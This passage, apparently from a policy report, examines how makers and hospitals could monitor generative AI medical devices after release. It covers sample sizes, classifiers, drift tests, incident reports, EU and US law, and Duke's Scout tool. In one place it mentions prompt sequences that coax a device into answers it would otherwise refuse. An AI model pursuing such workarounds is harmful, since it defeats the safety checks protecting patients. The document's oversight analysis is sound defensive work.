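| What to detect | Data needed | Who usually holds them | What should trigger action |
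|---|---|---|---|
| Falling performance | Outputs, and correct answers to compare them with | The maker may have the outputs; the hospital has later diagnoses | An error rate above a preset limit, overall or for one group of patients |
| Use outside the intended use | Requests, the user's role, the patient's age and the setting | The maker may have the requests; the hospital knows the rest | A preset number of outside requests, lower for dangerous kinds |
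| Harm | What happened to the patient | The hospital, the family doctor or the patient | A single serious case |

The hospital knows which patients turned out to have lung cancer, but the manufacturer may never learn this, even if it stores every draft. The hospital, in turn, can't see that the same fault has appeared in forty other clinics. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), an April draft known as N93, places the legal responsibility for monitoring on the manufacturer, but says the manufacturer may depend on hospitals for much of the data.

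### Rerunning the tests

The simplest method is to repeat the tests from before release. In its discussion paper, the FDA calls this re-benchmarking and suggests comparing the results with thresholds set in advance. Re-benchmarking is a good way to notice that a supplier has replaced the language model, because the test questions stay the same. Innolitics proposed in 2024 that makers rerun a test every night to catch unannounced changes.

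Coleman and Pencina (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, suggest a less burdensome testing schedule for devices that adapt to new data. The maker would reuse its original test data and test less often as the device keeps passing. This suits a device that changes gradually better than it suits a rented model, which the supplier could leave unchanged for a year and then replace the day after a test.

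A fixed test also can't reveal a change in patients or users. If the cough clinic starts seeing many people with an accent that was rare in the test recordings, the nightly score will stay the same.

*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes organising monitoring by capabilities that several tools share, such as summarising, which is used for both discharge summaries and notes of recorded consultations. A hospital that found one tool leaving out symptoms would have a reason to check its other summarising tools, especially any that run on the same model.

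### How many conversations to read

The FDA is also considering periodic reviews in which clinicians read a sample of real inputs and outputs. The main difficulty is how many they would have to read. If a fraction *p* of conversations contain a problem, the chance that *n* randomly chosen conversations contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 300 conversations, that chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%:

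(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If a sample contains no problems, the 95% upper bound on the problem rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of conversations reviewed. This approximation works well for samples of 30 or more. For a sample of 300, it gives the bound of about 1% used earlier. At that rate, a million conversations could still include 10,000 out-of-scope answers.

| Conversations reviewed, no problem found | 95% upper bound | Possible cases in a million |
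|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 450,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The same formula gives the sample size needed to detect a rare use. If doctors use the tool in an unexpected way once in 1,000 conversations, the maker must review about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At five minutes per conversation, an expert would need 250 hours.

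The first two rows of the table match thresholds that Duke University's health system uses for Scout, a tool it built. Scout answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record and cites the source notes. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes its first 11 months. Staff can save a prompt for reuse. Before sharing one among about five people, they must test it on at least 5 patients with a success rate above 85%. Before sharing it among up to about 20 people, they must evaluate at least 30 runs. Samples this small can rule out only very common faults, and Yeh and colleagues note that nobody has independently validated the thresholds.

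In an earlier trial, reviewers checked 187 of Scout's claims and found none fabricated, which puts the upper bound on the fabrication rate at about 1.6% per claim. If a typical answer contained ten claims and fabrications occurred independently, up to 15% of answers could still include at least one fabrication.

These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every problem they read. If they recognise only 80%, finding the once-in-1,000 use takes about 3,750 reviews. At Duke, clinicians testing a discharge summary task found that the model sometimes misread doses written out in words and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians document doses could spot the error. Duke changed the task to copy medication details word for word, and later added this rule to Scout's general instructions. The clinicians caught the error before the task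 went into clinical use, so this example supports expert testing more than monitoring.

The sample also has to suit the question. The fifth of users who used Scout most accounted for 59% of its tasks, so a random sample of tasks would mostly show those users' habits. A maker that wants to know how many doctors misuse a tool should sample by doctor as well as by task.

### Sorting requests by purpose

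A program can read every request and sort it by purpose, leaving experts to read the most worrying ones. The earlier dose example shows how much this could help. Each month, the tool handled 200,000 consultations, including 1,000 dose questions, of which it answered 40 wrongly, harming 4 patients. If experts read 300 random consultations a month, they would need 50 months for a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong dose, and by then the tool would have harmed about 200 patients.

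Now suppose a classifier catches 90% of dose questions and wrongly flags 1% of the other consultations. It flags 2,890 consultations a month, of which 900 contain a dose question. If the experts read 300 of these flagged consultations, they can expect to find three or four wrong doses in the first month.

However, the raw count from this classifier would be misleading, because it flags 1.4% of consultations, almost three times the true share of dose questions. Before using its counts as a trigger, the maker should measure the classifier's error rates on requests that people have labelled. The maker also needs to keep reading some conversations at random, because a classifier only finds the kinds of use that somebody thought to list.

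IMDRF recommends considering this kind of classification for generative AI, with risky requests passed to a person or a supervising system. It also suggests looking for workarounds, such as a series of prompts that together get an answer the device would otherwise refuse to give.

The Duke study comes closest to a published measurement of off-purpose use. Yeh and colleagues used a language model to classify 80,465 tasks from 2,635 users. Direct patient care accounted for 92.5% of tasks, research for 2.1% and administration for 1.1%. They also classified what each prompt asked Scout to do, and 14.7% of tasks were requests to "evaluate or derive" something, which includes scores, risk assessments and recommendations. The share was 43.4% among registered nurses, a small group who had joined through early trials.

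Scout is not supposed to diagnose or recommend treatment, so some of these requests, such as one for a patient's correct triage level in the emergency department, may have been outside its purpose. The researchers don't present 14.7% as the rate of off-purpose use. The true rate could be lower, because the category also includes harmless calculations and checks on whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. It could also be higher, because a request to write an intensive care "assessment and plan" would probably count as drafting under the classifier's rules, although such a plan normally recommends treatment.

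The researchers did not estimate the classifier's accuracy. It also classified only the prompts, so the results don't show whether Scout gave the recommendations that users asked for. A maker could get a more useful figure by creating a category for each exclusion in its statement of intended use and classifying the answers too.

### Watching for drift

A statistical drift test compares recent data with data from the testing period. The easiest version compares only inputs, such as patients' ages or the length of recordings. It doesn't need correct answers, so the maker can run it every day, but it shows only that something has changed.

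The Epic sepsis model, which performed badly in the Michigan study described earlier, also provides a documented case of drift. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because it was producing spurious alerts after the COVID-19 pandemic changed the hospital's mix of patients. A count of alerts can reveal a change like this quickly, but not how many of the alerts are wrong, because a hospital in a pandemic may really have more severely ill patients.

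Language models also make drift harder to detect, because their answers vary even when nothing has changed. IMDRF suggests metrics that separate this expected variation from drift. It also suggests an investigation when clinicians often override a device whose model seems to be working normally.

Doctors' corrections to the note-taking tool's drafts are harder to interpret. If doctors correct fewer drafts each month, the drafts may be improving or the doctors may be reading less carefully. A second clinician could distinguish the two by independently grading some of the signed notes.

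The maker then has to decide how bad a result must be before it acts. Suppose 2% of drafts normally contain a serious error and clinicians grade 300 drafts a month. They should find about 6 drafts with serious errors. If the maker investigates whenever they find 11 or more, it has about a 4% chance of a false alarm each month, or about 40% over a year. If the error rate doubles, the rule has about a two-in-three chance of detecting the change each month. Waiting for two such months in a row would nearly eliminate false alarms, but patients would be exposed to a real increase in errors for longer.

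Small groups are much harder to monitor. If 30 of the 300 drafts are for patients over 80 and the error rate for those drafts doubles, the expected number of errors rises from 0.6 to 1.2, which nobody would notice. The maker would have to grade extra drafts for that group or combine several months of results.

IMDRF recommends setting triggers in advance, such as a sustained decline in a safety-critical measure or a significant gap between groups of patients, but N93 gives no numerical thresholds for them. The FDA also seems undecided. In September 2025, it asked the public what should trigger a reassessment, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025).

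### Complaints and incident reports

A complaint may alert the maker to harm too rare to appear in a sample. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they recurred. Hospitals and importers also have reporting duties.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports to the FDA from 2010 to 2023 on products from a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. The database doesn't record how often people use each device, and the makers of these two may report more diligently, so the high counts don't show that these products are the most dangerous.

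Many reports lacked basic information. None gave the location of the event, and 32% had no date, compared with about 22% of reports on medical devices in general. The reports' categories were also unreliable. Two reports were filed as deaths, but neither contained evidence that the device was responsible. In another case, a heart analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer filed this as an injury and then traced it to a human analyst's mistake.

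A small number of reports isn't reassuring either. One platform for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

Some AI failures are visible only across many patients, and better forms would not solve that problem. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease. If one patient is healthy, the device may still be working properly. If it gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is badly calibrated, but no single case would lead anyone to file a report. Doctors who find a tool useless may also ignore it without telling anyone.

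Even finding the relevant reports is difficult. In *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, researchers had to adapt their searches to each regulator's database and screen the results by hand, because device naming systems had no codes for AI. The international problem codes are of limited help because they group faults in AI systems with faults in ordinary programs, according to *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*.

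Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers also report every three months if they have substantially changed the training data or the conditions of use. Hospitals would learn more about planned changes from these reports, but the reports would be less useful for detecting drift, because a manufacturer may not know that the patient population has changed.

Incident reports are most useful as a starting point for a wider search. If a pharmacist reports one wrong dose for a child, the maker can search its logs for similar questions and warn the doctors who asked them. Duke can do this for saved prompts because it records each use with the response and its citations.

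### What the law requires

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to check that a high-risk system still complies after release. They will need a monitoring plan and must collect data throughout the system's life. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which could have helped with the surgical risk score and the ward alarms. Deployers must monitor the system according to its instructions, tell the provider about risks, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

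Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. For medical devices, this duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already covers injuries. Device makers can build the Article 72 plan into their existing surveillance system.

Under the EU device regulation, manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefit and risk. This duty suits AI better than individual reports do, because a run of minor errors can require action even if no single error would. But it works only if somebody notices and records the errors, and the manufacturer knows roughly how many to expect.

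American device law focuses more on review before release. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the agency order a manufacturer to collect data on a marketed device. According to Coleman and Pencina, the FDA has called this authority limited and acknowledged that it lacks the resources to do much more of this surveillance.

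N93 goes further than incident reporting by suggesting that makers of generative devices consider monitoring how people use their devices, since users may repurpose or misuse them. It recommends logging inputs, outputs, model versions and user interactions, so that a maker can trace a failure and return to an earlier version. It also separates continuous, mostly automated monitoring from structured studies of how well a device works in clinical practice. A maker following N93 would still have to choose its own sample sizes. N93 is neither regulation nor guidance, and IMDRF doesn't claim that it covers generative AI comprehensively.

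### Less evidence before release, more afterwards?

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a generative AI device's benefits and risks before release if its maker monitors it more closely afterwards. Lenz points out that existing FDA guidance already allows data collected after release to fill some gaps, but says the agency has been reluctant to allow this in practice.

There is a reasonable case for relying more on monitoring after release. A study before release tests one version on a limited group of patients, and the model may have changed by the time the study is published. Some risks also take time to develop. IMDRF notes that overreliance on a device may not be detectable in testing or early use. Innolitics argues that relying more on monitoring would give the FDA more evidence and cost makers less, because studies before release can bankrupt a company that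 has nothing to sell yet. Innolitics makes its money from such companies, but it is right that no trial will include every question a million users might ask.

The most serious objection is that patients are harmed before monitoring detects anything. In the dose example, even a good classifier would detect the problem only after about four patients had been hurt, and the maker would then need time to fix it.

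The change would also make uncertainty favour the maker. Suppose a serious error is acceptable only if it occurs less than once in 1,000 conversations, and reviewers find none in 300. That result would not show that the product is safe enough to release, but it would also give the FDA no evidence for withdrawing a product already released. One solution would be an authorisation that expires unless the maker provides the missing evidence by a fixed date.

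Outcomes are also hard to observe. If the tool leaves lung cancer off its list of causes, the diagnosis may come a year later at another hospital, and nobody may connect it to the draft. Reviewers can judge from a transcript that advice was wrong, but usually not whether it hurt anyone. The FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. Using them to read every conversation would cost less than paying people to do it, but a supervising model might make the same mistakes as the device.

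Privacy limits who can read users' conversations. Duke runs Scout itself and requires users to acknowledge that their activity is logged, but an outside company may have no right to read a hospital's consultations. Coleman and Pencina propose a shared registry in which software at each health system turns patient records into anonymous summaries, and only the summaries leave. The registry would work well for counting known problems across hospitals, but would be much less useful for discovering an unexpected use, which usually requires somebody to read the conversation.

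The trade also wouldn't cover many of the products people use most. The FDA often doesn't oversee wellness software, and in those cases it doesn't even expect makers to register their products, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025). Covington notes that the FDA accepts in its discussion paper that some or all healthcare uses of generative AI may not be the focus of its device oversight. The maker of a chatbot that explains blood tests to millions of people could therefore have weaker monitoring duties than the maker of a tool used in ten cough clinics. In Great Britain, device law places no surveillance duties on the maker of a note-taking tool that only summarises.

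It is also unclear who would do the monitoring. Arnold & Porter report that the FDA is asking how to divide it among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional bodies. If the agency accepts less evidence before deciding who is responsible, each party could assume that another is checking.

Relying on monitoring after release is easiest to defend when errors show up quickly, do little damage and can be reversed. Misspelled drug names in a draft probably meet these conditions, but errors in children's doses don't. For cases in between, the maker could limit how many patients are exposed at first, which fits IMDRF's suggestion of releasing a device in phases across several sites.

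Suppose the note-taking tool starts in a few clinics, and experts read the first 3,000 consultations before the maker releases it more widely. At the rates in the dose example, the expected number of harmed patients is 0.06, compared with 4 a month at full scale. The experts would have only a 45% chance of seeing even one wrong dose, but they would probably see about 15 dose questions, enough to learn that doctors ask them. The maker could then halt the wider release, test the tool on 500 dose questions and measure how often it gets them wrong, without involving any patients.
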